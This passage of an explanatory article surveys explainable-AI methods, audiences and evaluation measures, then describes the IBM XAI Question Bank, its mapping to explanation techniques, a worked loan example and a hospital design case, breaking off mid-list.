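# Matching AI explanations to what an audience asks: the question bank and its limits for non-experts

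## What explaining an AI system means, and to whom

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) trace this goal, which predates the term, to the expert systems of the 1980s, whose makers gave them ways to explain their conclusions. Explanation became harder as machine learning spread, because nobody writes the reasoning into a machine-learning model.

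A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan can train a model on its records of past loans. During training, a learning algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until the model's outputs fit what happened to those loans as closely as possible. Each piece of information that goes into the model, such as income, existing debt or years in the current job, is a feature. The output in this example is a score from 0 to 100, with 50 as the pass mark. A patient reader can follow a small model, which may have a dozen numbers, from start to finish, but a deep neural network has millions or billions, and reading them one by one doesn't show why an application failed. For such networks, researchers usually run a second procedure afterwards to produce a simplified account of what the model did, which is an approximation and can misdescribe the model.

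### One result or the whole model

A local explanation covers a single result, such as why one application scored 30. A global explanation covers how the model works in general, such as which features matter most across all applicants. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) gives the example of a farmer deciding when to plant, who may need a local explanation of one forecast, and a government body setting water policy, which may need a global explanation of the forecasting model. Neither kind can replace the other, because income can matter most across a bank's applicants and still play almost no part in one refusal.

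### The main forms

Suppose that the applicant with the score of 30 wants to know more. A feature-importance explanation shows how much each feature contributed: "Your income took 12.5 points off your score, and your existing debt took off 17.5." Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out the two best-known ways of getting such numbers. LIME fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behaviour in the close neighbourhood of one case. SHAP borrows from game theory the problem of dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The contribution of feature *i* is

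$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f_{S\cup\{i\}}-f_S\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features that leaves out *i*, and *f* with a subscript is the output that the model gives from that group alone. In words: add the feature to every possible group of the others, note how far the output moves each time, and take a weighted average. With two features the arithmetic is short. Say the output is 60 with no information about the applicant, 50 with income alone, 45 with debt alone and 30 with both. Income moves the score by −10 if it comes first and by −15 if it comes after debt, so its contribution is −12.5. Debt's is −17.5 by the same reckoning, and 60 − 12.5 − 17.5 gives back the 30.

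Readers can easily infer too much from this sum. Hashemi and colleagues worry mainly that SHAP treats features as independent and ignores cause and effect, so the applicant cannot infer how paying off the debt would change the score. She also has to know what the features are, and a bar labelled "credit utilisation 0.83" won't help her if she doesn't know the term. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) starts from the premise that people need to understand how a feature relates to the outcome, how it was measured and what range of values it takes.

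A counterfactual explanation states what would have to differ for the result to change: "With 4,000 less debt, you would have got the loan." Hashemi and colleagues credit the standard method to Wachter and colleagues in 2017. The algorithm searches for a case *x′* that gets the desired output and is as close as possible to the real case *x*, with each feature's distance scaled by how much that feature normally varies. This search can propose changes that no one can make, so Ustun and colleagues restricted it in 2018 to feasible actions, which rules out advice to change one's race.

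The other forms of explanation are simpler. A rule gives conditions: "The model refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income and who has been in the job for under a year." Similar examples show comparable past cases: "These four past applicants resembled you, and none of them repaid." Other explanations give facts about data and accuracy: "The model was trained on loans made between 2015 and 2022, and it is right about 88 times in 100." *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey of user studies that dates from 2022, counts anything that helps people understand the AI as an explanation. That includes these facts and the model's confidence in a single prediction, although a confidence figure doesn't show why the model made that prediction.

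Most of the user studies Ma surveyed used simple models and yes-or-no predictions, and the forms above fit that setting best. Language models take in and produce text, so there is no neat table of features to rank. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) still apply the local and global distinction to them. Their global methods include circuit tracing, which follows a computation through the network's internal parts. They recommend it only for developers.

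### The audiences

Early attempts to sort the people who receive explanations were coarse. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) distinguished developers, theorists, ethicists and users. "Users" included the employee who operates an insurance company's pricing tool, the company's director and the client whose policy depends on the tool.

A hospital case shows why that is too broad. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system under development that predicts how much longer each patient will need intensive care, so that coordinators can decide whom to move when beds run out. The developers want to find the model's faults. The coordinator is a domain expert, someone trained in the field where the system operates, and wants to check a prediction against clinical experience. The patient is a decision subject, someone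 the system helps others make a decision about, and may never see its screen. Regulators want evidence that the product meets the law. Other systems also have lay users, who have no training in AI or the field and use the system for their own purposes, such as someone who types symptoms into an app at home.

The law groups these audiences differently. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts its duties mainly on the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it professionally. Hummel and colleagues point out that the Act does little to address the needs of the clinician using the system and leaves the relation between clinician and patient largely implicit.

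Dhar and colleagues rate each audience on knowledge of the field and on technical knowledge. Developers rate low on the first and high on the second, doctors the reverse, patients low on both, and auditors in the middle on both. These ratings are judgements, but surveys support the low technical rating for doctors. In a very small 2026 survey of cancer doctors in Luxembourg, *Oncologists' knowledge, attitudes and needs about artificial intelligence in clinical oncology*, 22 of the 25 respondents had no formal training in AI, although all 25 had used a large language model. A much wider 2025 review of 55 studies, *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, found that physicians and trainees had moderate knowledge of the concepts but usually limited technical knowledge. Most of the studies behind that finding relied on doctors' ratings of themselves.

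A cardiologist and the cardiologist's patient are both non-experts here, because neither is trained in AI, but they know different things. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to ranking people on a single scale from novice to expert. They separate formal knowledge (the kind found in textbooks), instrumental knowledge (how to use the tools) and personal knowledge (what someone has lived through). Each kind can concern machine learning, the field where it is applied, or the wider social setting. A patient may have no formal knowledge of medicine but a great deal of personal knowledge of the illness. Experience with one technology can also shape what people expect of another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical practitioners asked for a primer on AI but already expected its output to be imperfect, because they had worked with other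 clinical technology.

This mixture makes it hard to tell which form suits whom without asking the users. Dhar and colleagues assign LIME and SHAP to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to doctors, patients and auditors. But eight of the cardiovascular professionals interviewed in 2026 for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* wanted a combination of forms. Most found SHAP excellent for a quick first look and would keep counterfactuals for predictions that seemed doubtful. Designers can also start from the questions people ask, using the XAI Question Bank, a list that IBM researchers published in 2020. A domain expert will often ask whether the intensive-care system's prediction makes medical sense, while a decision subject, according to *GFGE* (2026), asks why the outcome occurred or what could change it.

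### Five measures that are easy to confuse

The clinicians' answers show what they wanted. Finding out whether SHAP improved their understanding of the model or their treatment of patients requires a different kind of study.

| Measure | Typical question or task | Study that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated need | "What would you want to know about this refusal?" | Interviews, workshops, surveys; observation can add needs that people show only by their confusion |
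| Satisfaction | Rate how satisfying or helpful an explanation is | Questionnaire after people have seen the explanation |
| Perceived understanding | Rate how well you understand the system | Questionnaire, best repeated after a test |
| Measured understanding | Predict the model's output for a new case, spot its errors, answer a quiz | Test with known right answers, usually within an experiment |
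| Quality of decisions | Decide a case with the AI's advice, including cases where the advice is wrong | Experiment with a comparison group, or a field study that follows outcomes |

An explanation need is something a person wants or has to know about a system. Usefulness is a gain in understanding, decisions or action, which researchers can establish only by comparing people who had the explanation with people who did the same task without it. A person's own rating of an explanation's helpfulness is perceived usefulness, which is closer to satisfaction. The refused applicant may have a real need and a good claim to an answer, and still receive a chart that leaves her no better at predicting the model's output or getting the next loan. The central puzzle about explanations for non-experts is why there can be such a gap between the top and bottom rows of the table.

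Designers have often assumed that a good result in one row comes with good results in the others. Hoffman and colleagues stated this as a hypothesis: good, satisfying explanations lead to a good mental model (a person's working picture of the system), which in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. The first link is hard to test because they define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. The first item on their satisfaction scale also asks about understanding, so a high score could reflect either satisfaction or understanding.

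Tests of understanding avoid this problem but take more work. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) showed people three image-recognition models that made identical decisions on five images and differed only in their explanations, then asked which model would be most accurate on new images. Only people who understood the explanations had a basis for choosing. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of group recommendations, gave people a six-question quiz and asked them to rate their own understanding before and after it. The analysis used the later ratings, which people gave after trying to apply what they knew.

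Ratings and logs are far more common. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 user studies and counted 126 measurements of the explanations themselves. Only 13 of these were records of behaviour, such as clicks and time spent; the rest came mainly from questionnaires. Just 34 of the 121 studies reported how much participants knew about AI, so readers often cannot tell whether a result applies to non-experts. Clicks are also limited as evidence of understanding. In a 2026 hospital study, *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of their rosters, and those who looked more were more satisfied, but nobody tested whether they read the charts correctly.

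*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) shows that satisfaction can be a misleading measure of whether an explanation helps. In the study, 189 people in the United States chose the best age for hypothetical people to claim Social Security, the public pension. After each of ten practice cases, one group got an informative explanation ("this person has a long lifespan, so they should file later"), one got an empty one (filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run"), and one got none. All three groups then did ten test cases without help. The informative group missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, the empty group by 3.05 and the group without explanations by 2.87. Yet the informative and empty groups were equally satisfied with the agent that gave the explanations.

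The evidence that the informative text was useful is weaker than the contrast suggests. People who read it had clearly lower error than those given empty explanations, but their lead over people given no explanation could be due to chance (p = 0.07). They did earn significantly higher accuracy bonuses than either group. The "AI" was also a pension calculator, and the researchers wrote its explanations, so the test measured what people learned about pensions more than what they learned about a model.

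Measured understanding of an AI does not guarantee good decisions either. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested two kinds of explanation from a simulated AI that judged whether plates of food exceeded a given share of fat, and was sometimes wrong. The explanation was either four similar plates or a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer and were right 64% of the time with either kind. In another, 65 people judged the plates themselves with the AI's advice. Most of them preferred and trusted the ingredient list, and they rated their understanding the same with both. But when the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredients.

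The difference there was in appropriate reliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Neither the prediction test nor the ratings had detected this difference. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Later work supports at least the finding about ratings. The literature review in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) cites a comparison in which perceived explainability was closely associated with trust but only modestly with accuracy on the task.

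Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort is the reason. Someone who must predict the AI's output has to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can skip it and take the AI's advice. They also ran the decision task in person with 11 people, mostly graduate students, who thought aloud. Eight of the 11 preferred the similar plates, the reverse of the online result, and the researchers think that talking aloud made participants pay more attention to the explanations. Asking people in an interview what they want an AI system to explain may well have the same effect.

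## Interviews with designers: how the question bank was made

The XAI Question Bank grew out of a list that Lim and Dey published in 2009 for context-aware applications, which are programs that respond to sensor data, such as a phone that mutes itself when its owner seems to be in a meeting. Lim and Dey described scenarios involving these programs to a crowd of people, collected their questions, and sorted them into "intelligibility types". The types included input, output, certainty and control, along with five about how the program gets from input to output: how, why, why not, what if and what else. The phone's owner might ask why it went silent, how certain the detection of a meeting was, or how to stop the phone from muting itself again.

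Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, kept four of these types but worked in the opposite direction from Lim and Dey, who had started from people's questions. Liao and colleagues, who worked at IBM Research, started from the explanations that algorithms could already produce and worked back to the questions those explanations would answer. They first made the bank as a prompt for interviews with product designers about explainability. They expected few of the designers to know the techniques, and plain questions let both sides discuss what users need without going into the algorithms.

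### From methods to questions

Liao and colleagues first surveyed the technical literature, separating methods of explanation from the algorithms that carry them out. LIME and SHAP, for instance, are two algorithms for one method, local feature importance. They took three groups of methods from a classification by Guidotti and colleagues (global methods, local methods, and methods that show how the result changes when the case changes) and added a fourth, explanation by example. They left out distinctions that matter mainly to data scientists, such as whether a technique works on every type of model or only one, which left them with nine methods.

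Liao and colleagues then matched each method to the questions it could answer. How, Why, Why not and What if came directly from Lim and Dey. The matching added two more categories: "How to be that", which counterfactual explanations answer, and "How to still be this", which is answered by techniques that find how far a case can change before the result does. They added both because a technique could answer them, before any designer or user had supplied such a question.

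Liao and colleagues also counted facts about a system as explanations, so they added three categories for such facts: Input, Output and Performance. Input refers to the training data and was renamed Data in later versions. They gave each of the nine categories a leading question and two or three further examples.

The table gives one question per category from the finished bank, slightly simplified from the wording reproduced in *From Black Boxes to Conversations* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2022). An "instance" is a single case, and a "prediction" is any output, including a score or a recommendation. The last column phrases each question as the refused loan applicant, who scored 30 and needed 50, might ask it.

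| Category | Sample question | The loan applicant's version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What kind of data does the system learn from? | Whose past loans did the bank use? |
| Output | What does the system output mean? | What does a score of 30 mean? |
| Performance | How often does the system make mistakes? | How often does it refuse people who would have repaid? |
| How | How does the system make predictions? | How does it score applicants in general? |
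| Why | Why is this instance given this prediction? | Why did I score 30? |
| Why not | Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q? | Why did I fail instead of passing? |
| What if | What would the system predict if this feature changed? | What would I score with 2,000 less debt? |
| How to be that | How should this instance change to get a different prediction? | What would I have to change to reach 50? |
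| How to still be this | What is the scope of change permitted to still get the same prediction? | (From someone who passed) How far could my income fall before I failed? |

The categories overlap. "With 4,000 less debt, you would have got the loan" is a fair answer to both *Why not* and *How to be that*.

### Twenty interviews at IBM

Liao and colleagues recruited 20 people through IBM's internal chat groups. Most were designers or user researchers, though the group also included a data scientist, a product lead and a project manager. Five worked on support for business decisions and five on medical systems. Three worked on tools for training or customising AI models, and three led design teams across several products. The other four worked on human resources, a company social network, natural resource analysis and a customer-service chatbot.

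Liao puts the number of products at 16 in the slides of a later talk, also called *Questioning the AI*. Based on the percentages in the original paper, 11 of these told users something about the data or the algorithm, and only 6 explained individual results. Many of the designers were therefore talking about explanations that their own product did not yet offer.

Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The designer picked a product whose users they thought needed to understand the AI, and described how it worked. Next, the designer listed as many questions as possible that users would ask about it. The interviewer then showed the designer the question bank, as a set of cards with one category on each, and asked whether users had asked such questions or might ask them. This order was a good choice because the designers wrote their own lists before the cards could influence them.

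To save time, Liao and colleagues merged some of the cards after a pilot. They put Why and Why not on one card, and What if and the two "How to be" categories on another. This left six cards, plus a blank one for anything missing. The designers' rankings therefore can't be used to compare Why with Why not, or What if with How to be that.

The recordings ran to about 1,000 minutes. Liao and colleagues extracted 607 passages that had to do with explainability, and found 170 user questions in the interviews. Of these, 124 fitted one of the nine categories and 46 did not. They dropped 22 of the 46 as too specific to one product. One of the dropped questions was "what is the summary of the article?", which asks a system to do its job and has little to do with explaining it. The other 24 yielded five new forms of question, which went into an extra group called Others:

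- how the system will change over time
- how to improve it
- why it uses, or ignores, a particular feature, rule or piece of data
- what a technical term means
- what results other people have had with it

Excluding the 22 dropped questions, the nine categories covered 124 of the remaining 148, or 84%. That share is high for categories drawn largely from technical papers, but the categories are broad. A question about the size of the training sample counted as covered because it concerned training data, although the original Input card had no question about size. Liao and colleagues added such questions to the existing categories as new forms, so the interviews extended the bank both within and beyond the nine categories.

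The finished bank holds about 50 questions, though the exact number depends on how you count. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, count 49, while Ma puts the total at more than 50. Nguyen and colleagues get 73 by splitting lines that contain several questions. One line, on how, why and in what way a system will adapt, change, drift or improve, accounts for 11 of the 73.

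### What the designers put first and last

When time allowed, the designers sorted the cards by which needs a product should address first. The Why and Why not card often ranked highest, and such questions came up for every product. The designers said users ask them mostly after an unexpected result. Many Why questions are really Why not questions, because the user wants to know why the result wasn't the one they expected.

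The techniques of the time handled that poorly. One person who worked on a sales inventory tool had tried LIME, which could attribute a poor sales forecast to a garment's boot cut but couldn't show whether a skinny cut would have done better. Others, who worked with text, found that highlighting the words behind a prediction did not help explain a mistake.

Designers repeatedly ranked performance last, especially for users without AI training and for less critical decisions, which surprised Liao and colleagues. The designers said that lay users struggle to interpret an accuracy figure, and that a small difference in accuracy wouldn't change what users do, since they have to check the output anyway. They found confidence scores no more useful, because users can't tell from a score of 67% whether to act on the result. They thought users would get more from knowing where a system fails and whether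 it is good enough for the task. Doctors looking for tumours, for example, accept many false alarms because missing a tumour is much worse, so they need to know which kind of mistake the system tends to make.

One of the reasons was designers' worry that a system would do worse on real data than on the test data behind the published figure, and that the discrepancy would put users off. Liao and colleagues note that product teams usually worry about users trusting the AI too little, and look to explanations to increase adoption. Performance may therefore rank low partly because suppliers would rather not draw attention to it, even though a refused loan applicant could have good reason to ask how often the model is wrong.

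What if and the two related categories also ranked low, and the designers mentioned only three user questions of this kind. This result is harder to take at face value because few commercial products offered such explanations then, and earlier research had suggested that people ask for a type of explanation more once they know it exists. When shown the card, several designers quickly found uses for it. One pictured supply-chain managers changing the system's first recommendation to see how the cost would change. Liao and colleagues also discuss the complaint about the boot-cut garment under Why, although it is a What if question.

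Another 2020 study, Kuźba and Biecek's *What Would You Ask the Machine Learning Model?*, found far more demand. It put a chatbot online that discussed a model predicting who would survive the sinking of the *Titanic*. Visitors could enter their own age, sex and ticket class, see their predicted chance of survival and type any question they liked. Of 621 conversations collected over two weeks, 73 included a general why question and 72 a what-if question, such as what would happen if the visitor were older. Only one included a question about why two passengers received different predictions.

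These visitors came mostly from data-science circles, and some may have seen a demonstration of what the chatbot could do. A game about a shipwreck also encourages people to imagine being someone else. Their questions are therefore a poor guide to what a doctor would ask. Still, they suggest that What if questions come easily to people who can change the inputs and see an answer at once. Users of most of the IBM products could not do this. The chatbot study's findings on performance were similar to those from the interviews. Visitors asked about accuracy or confidence only a few times, even though they were unusually well placed to understand the answers.

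The relevance of the remaining cards depended more on timing and on who was asking. People asked about data and output mostly when they were new to a system and deciding whether it suited their work. The most common question about output was how to make the best use of it. "How" questions came mainly from people who knew something about AI or analytics, or who could adjust the model. One person working on a medical product couldn't imagine a busy doctor stopping to read about the AI, but thought doctors would want some confirmation of how it reached its decisions. A designer on another product would simply have told users that it matched keywords.

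### What changes the questions

Liao and colleagues used the designers' reasons for moving a card up or down to list factors that affect what users ask. The first was motivation. A supply-chain manager who learns that a delivery will be late wants to know why, because the right response depends on the cause. The manager can do nothing about a storm but may be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. Users of a medical system wanted to know how it extracted information from clinical notes so that they could write their notes to suit it.

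People also have different questions when they first meet a system, when they start to rely on it, when it produces something odd, when it breaks down and when it changes. The type of data matters too. A lay user may not know or care which algorithm is running, but can see whether the system works with text, pictures or a table of figures. Other factors are the stakes and complexity of the decision and the time available to make it. Users also differ in their knowledge of AI and of the field, their attitude to AI and their responsibilities. Liao and colleagues offer this list as a guide to where a designer should look, but draw no conclusion about how any of these factors changes the questions.

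One of the motivations suggests why an explanation can answer a question and still be of little use. A product lead or designer on a clinical system said that doctors dislike being told, in effect, "this is how I do it, take it or leave it". The person said doctors already know how to choose a treatment and need help with everything around that choice. The team instead built the system to look for evidence as a doctor would. It finds a medical paper, checks that it matches the patient, and shows the statements for and against the treatment. If this account is right, a faithful answer to Why might not help a doctor, because it explains the part of the work the doctor already knows how to do.

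Designers also had to fit explanations around other demands. Doctors cared most about an undisturbed workflow, which each added explanation could interrupt. Companies wanted to protect proprietary data and avoid legal trouble. Some explanations exposed reasoning that users found wrong or outdated, which turned them against the product. Teams with a release date were reluctant to spend time on explanations. In the slides, Liao quotes a designer who described everybody as "feeling their way in the dark with no lights". The designers ranked the cards by what a product should address first, so the order reflects these pressures as well as users' curiosity.

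### Weaknesses in the design

Liao and colleagues deliberately drew their first list of questions from available algorithms. They wanted to learn how existing techniques could serve real products, so a question that no technique could answer was of little use to them. They also knew of published usability guidelines for AI systems, some of which concern explanation, such as making clear what a system can do. Sipos and colleagues think the bank omitted such needs because the guidelines gave designers no practical way to meet them. They object that whether something counts as a need should not depend on whether anyone can satisfy it.

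The objection is sound for anyone who uses the bank as a record of what people want to know. The interviews did add other questions, and the Others group came from them, but only if a designer thought of a question and the researchers judged that it applied beyond one product. Even so, the finished bank extends well beyond the techniques it started from. Nguyen and colleagues examined what each of their 73 questions would take to answer and found that only 23 need a method that probes the model's reasoning. The other 50 need documentation, another run of the model, or knowledge from outside it.

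A more serious weakness is that no users took part. The 170 "user questions" mix questions that designers had heard with ones they thought users would ask. This is easy to miss in later descriptions. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) says that the team had "crowdsourced" the questions from designers, whereas Lim and Dey had crowdsourced theirs from people imagining themselves as users. A designer who has spent years on a product may have heard from far more users than a researcher could interview, but is more likely to remember a question someone asked than a moment when someone was confused and said nothing.

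The choice of products also limits the findings. All the designers worked for IBM, mostly on systems that support analysis and decisions at work, and each chose a product whose users seemed to need explanations. The interviews therefore cannot show how common such needs are. The users were largely professionals, such as doctors, analysts and supply-chain managers, and a patient or a refused loan applicant may well ask different questions. The products also date from before 2020. Liao, Pribić and colleagues describe the bank as a tool for explaining supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The rankings are best read as a record of what designers of such products thought at that time.

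Liao and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say they cannot claim a complete analysis of users' needs, because the questions came through practitioners, and that design practice may differ at other companies. Their focus on high-stakes products, they add, may have made the need for explanation look greater than it is elsewhere, and demand could shift as more designers get access to the techniques. They call the bank "just a starting point" and propose that others extend it by questioning users of different types of AI system directly. They also suggest that product teams could check their designs against the categories or have users sort the cards. By May 2023 Google Scholar listed 434 citations of the paper, but Sipos and colleagues found only a few studies that had used the bank to investigate what users need.

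## Matching questions to explanations, with a hospital case

A design team can use the question bank to choose explanations only if explanations answer questions. Philosophers have defended this view for decades. Van Fraassen (1980), in *Pragmatics of Explanation*, called an explanation "an answer to a why-question", as distinct from a statement or a list of statements. He compared this to being a son, since a man is a son only in relation to a parent. Similarly, "your income is 3,000 a month" is an explanation only when it helps to answer a question someone has asked.

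Miller (2017) brought this definition to AI researchers in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, after surveying more than 250 social science publications. Following the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, he treats a why-question as the word "why" in front of a yes-or-no question whose answer the asker takes for granted. "Why did the bank refuse me?" contains "Did the bank refuse me?", and the applicant who asks it assumes the answer is yes. If her file is still open, she needs to hear that first, because there is no refusal to explain.

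Many *Why* questions are really *Why not* questions about an alternative the person has in mind, which Miller calls the foil. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on questions, Art, a vegan who is allergic to chocolate, ate fruit for dessert. He ate fruit rather than ice cream because he is a vegan, but fruit rather than chocolate because of his allergy. The example counts against the view of philosophers such as Ruben and Temple, who thought contrast was an unnecessary complication because "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?" If eating the fruit already rules out both alternatives, their view makes the two questions about Art equivalent, even though they have different answers.

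Kitcher and Salmon's objection is harder to dismiss. They argued that van Fraassen's theory puts so few limits on what counts as relevant that almost anything could answer a why-question. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused her "because the model gave you a low score", which has the form of an answer but doesn't tell her why the score was low. Knowing the question narrows the choice of explanations, but it doesn't establish whether a particular answer is good.

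Liao and colleagues adopted the definition but put the "why" in brackets, because they also count facts about a system as explanations, whereas Miller deals only with explanations that give causes. Their version is more useful to a designer, because an applicant who wants to know how often the model is wrong needs an answer, whether or not a philosopher would call it an explanation.

### Choosing by question or by role

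The usual alternative is to choose explanations by the user's role. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, think the usual groups, such as developers, decision-makers and regulators, are too coarse for this. A doctor who starts using a risk-prediction system wants an overview of how it works, which calls for a global explanation. Later, the same doctor wants the reasons for one patient's score, which calls for a local explanation. People in different roles can also want the same thing, such as a check for bias.

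Liao and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion because many factors changed the questions in their interviews. They also cite Bromberger for the point that the quality of an explanation depends on the question. A person can find an explanation clear when trying to understand one thing and useless when trying to understand another.

A user's role is still worth knowing because it gives a team a first guess about what users need before it has met any. Role can also indicate what someone can do with an answer, which the question alone may not show. A loan officer and an applicant may both ask why a score was low, but only the officer may be able to override it.

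### The mapping guide

Once a team knows the questions, it has to find techniques that can answer them. The makers of the bank had worked from techniques to questions, and in 2021 Liao, Pribić and colleagues turned this round so that designers could start from the question. They compiled their guide from surveys of the field, revised it after comments from five data scientists and XAI researchers, and concentrated on techniques that were already in open-source toolkits. This is a shortened version:

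| Question category | Content of the answer | Example technique |
|---|---|---|
| How | The features, rules or decision tree that describe the model's general logic | Global feature importance; a simple decision tree that imitates the model |
| Why | The main features behind this result, a rule that guarantees it, or similar cases with the same result | LIME, SHAP, Anchors, ProtoDash |
| Why not | The changes that the other result would require, the features that secure the present one, or typical cases with the other result | CEM, ProtoDash |
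| How to be that | The features whose change would alter the result, or cases that differ slightly and had another result | CEM, DiCE |
| How to still be this | The ranges or rules that keep the result the same, or different cases with the same result | CEM, Anchors |
| What if | How the result moves when the user changes something | Partial dependence plot, What-If Tool |
| Performance | Accuracy figures, the uncertainty of each prediction, the model's strengths and limits | Precision and recall, Model Cards |
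| Data | The source, size and coverage of the training data | Datasheets, FactSheets |
| Output | What the output covers and how to use it in later work | FactSheets, Model Cards |

CEM, the Contrastive Explanation Method, looks for the features whose change, presence or absence would most alter a prediction. DiCE generates varied counterfactuals, Anchors finds rules, and ProtoDash selects representative cases. A partial dependence plot shows the model's output against one feature. Model Cards, Datasheets and FactSheets are standard forms in which developers describe a model or its data, so a team can answer questions in the last three categories largely by writing good documentation.

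CEM appears in three rows because the categories overlap. Liao and Varshney point out that the difference between *Why not* and *How to be that* can be subtle and depends on why the person is asking. Someone surprised by a result wants to know what separates this case from one with the expected result, while someone who hopes for a different result next time needs changes that are small or practical enough to make.

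Liao, Pribić and colleagues describe the guide as only a suggestion. They warn that it leaves out technical questions, such as when an after-the-fact explanation of a complex model is too unreliable to use. The pairings are experts' judgements, and the team did not test whether users do better with a matched explanation than with another.

### An invented loan

A small invented example shows how the answers differ. This bank is separate from the one with a pass mark of 50, and its whole model is one line:

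$$\text{score}=2\times\text{monthly income in thousands}-3\times\text{missed payments}+\text{years in current job}$$

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 8. One applicant earns 3,000 a month, has missed one payment and has been in her job for two years. Her score is 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, so the bank refuses her.

To answer *Why*, the bank has to compare her with someone. Suppose it picks a typical approved applicant:

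| Feature | Refused applicant | Typical approved applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousands) | 3 | 4 | 2 × (3 − 4) = −2 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | −3 × (1 − 0) = −3 |
| Years in job | 2 | 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Score | 5 | 11 | −6 |

The missed payment counted against her most. SHAP would give the same three numbers for this comparison, because the order of the features doesn't matter in a formula that only adds terms.

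Comparing the refused applicant with a different successful applicant gives a different answer. This one earns 6,000, has also missed one payment and has just started a new job, for a score of 12 − 3 + 0 = 9. Compared with this applicant, the refused applicant loses 6 points for her income, loses nothing for the missed payment and gains 2 for her time in the job. Both explanations are correct, but they use different foils. Whoever writes the explanation has to choose the foil, and a bank could choose the one that suits it.

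*How to be that* calls for a different calculation. She needs three more points, and any one of these changes would provide them if everything else stayed the same:

- no missed payment (6 − 0 + 2 = 8)
- an income of 4,500 (9 − 3 + 2 = 8)
- five years in the job (6 − 3 + 5 = 8)

Time in the job had the smallest effect in the table, yet three more years would be enough to get her the loan. A chart of feature importance is therefore a poor guide to what she should do.

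In a *What if* question, she chooses the change herself. She may look at the table and ask what would happen if she earned 4,000, like the typical approved applicant. Her score would be 8 − 3 + 2 = 7, and the bank would still refuse her.

People ask *how to still be this* to learn how much the features can change without changing the result. She would still be refused at any income below 4,500, as long as her other features stayed the same. This answer is more useful to people who want to keep the result they have. For example, the typical approved applicant would still get the loan if their income fell from 4,000 to 2,500.

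The answer to *How* is the formula itself, which is about as transparent as a model can be. The applicant could learn it by heart and still have questions that it cannot answer:

- Whose loans did the bank study when it chose these weights?
- How often does the formula reject people who would have repaid?
- Why does the bank use this formula at all, and why is the pass mark 8?
- The missed payment was the bank's own mistake. Who can correct it?
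- How do I appeal, and will a person look at my case?

The questions about past loans and error rates belong under *Data* and *Performance*, and documents could answer them. The guide has no row for questions about the bank's reasons, the disputed record or the appeal. Those questions are about the institution that uses the model, so no technique for explaining the model will answer them.

### The hospital project

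Liao, Pribić and colleagues turned the guide into a four-step design process. They developed it in workshops with 11 volunteers from their company and revised it after feedback from 10 more people. In 2020 they tried it with a team building a prediction system for a large hospital. The system would estimate a patient's risk of an adverse event, such as an unplanned hospital stay, so that staff could find high-risk patients and manage their care better. It used a recurrent neural network, a type of model suited to sequences of events. The team had trained it mainly on claims from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that covers mostly older people.

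The first step was to collect questions. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four through the company and five from the hospital, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The interviewers first asked how participants assessed risk and prevented hospital stays, then asked them to imagine an AI system that could help. They then asked what participants would want to know about the system, why, and what a good answer would look like. The interviews produced 54 questions, between 3 and 12 per person, and 37 passages about the reasons behind them. The person who asked 12 had worked with AI a great deal, so the number of questions may partly reflect how much someone already knows.

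In step 2, the team sorted the questions into the bank's categories and gave priority to the four that came up most. All nine participants asked *Why*, six asked *How to be that*, five asked about *Data* and four about *Performance*. The unanimous interest in *Why* is a little less impressive because one of the prompts asked what the AI should answer "when you look at its risk prediction for a patient".

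The clinicians' interest in data surprised the researchers, because nobody had mentioned training data when describing the system. The clinicians worried that the patients in that data might differ from their own. When they asked about performance, they wanted to know which patients the system would handle badly, and they never mentioned standard accuracy figures. This supports what the designers in the earlier interviews had said about users and accuracy.

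Sorting the questions could also change their meaning. One participant asked what had worked for earlier patients with the same risk profile, explaining that general guidelines were not personal enough. The researchers filed this under *How to be that*. But that category covers what would change the model's prediction, and she wanted to know what would help her patient, which can be different. For example, if very sick people tend to take a certain drug, a model may learn to associate the drug with hospital stays. Deleting the drug from a patient's record would then lower the predicted risk without making the patient any safer.

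The team analysed the participants' reasons separately and turned them into five requirements. The system should help staff to:

- learn something about a patient that isn't obvious
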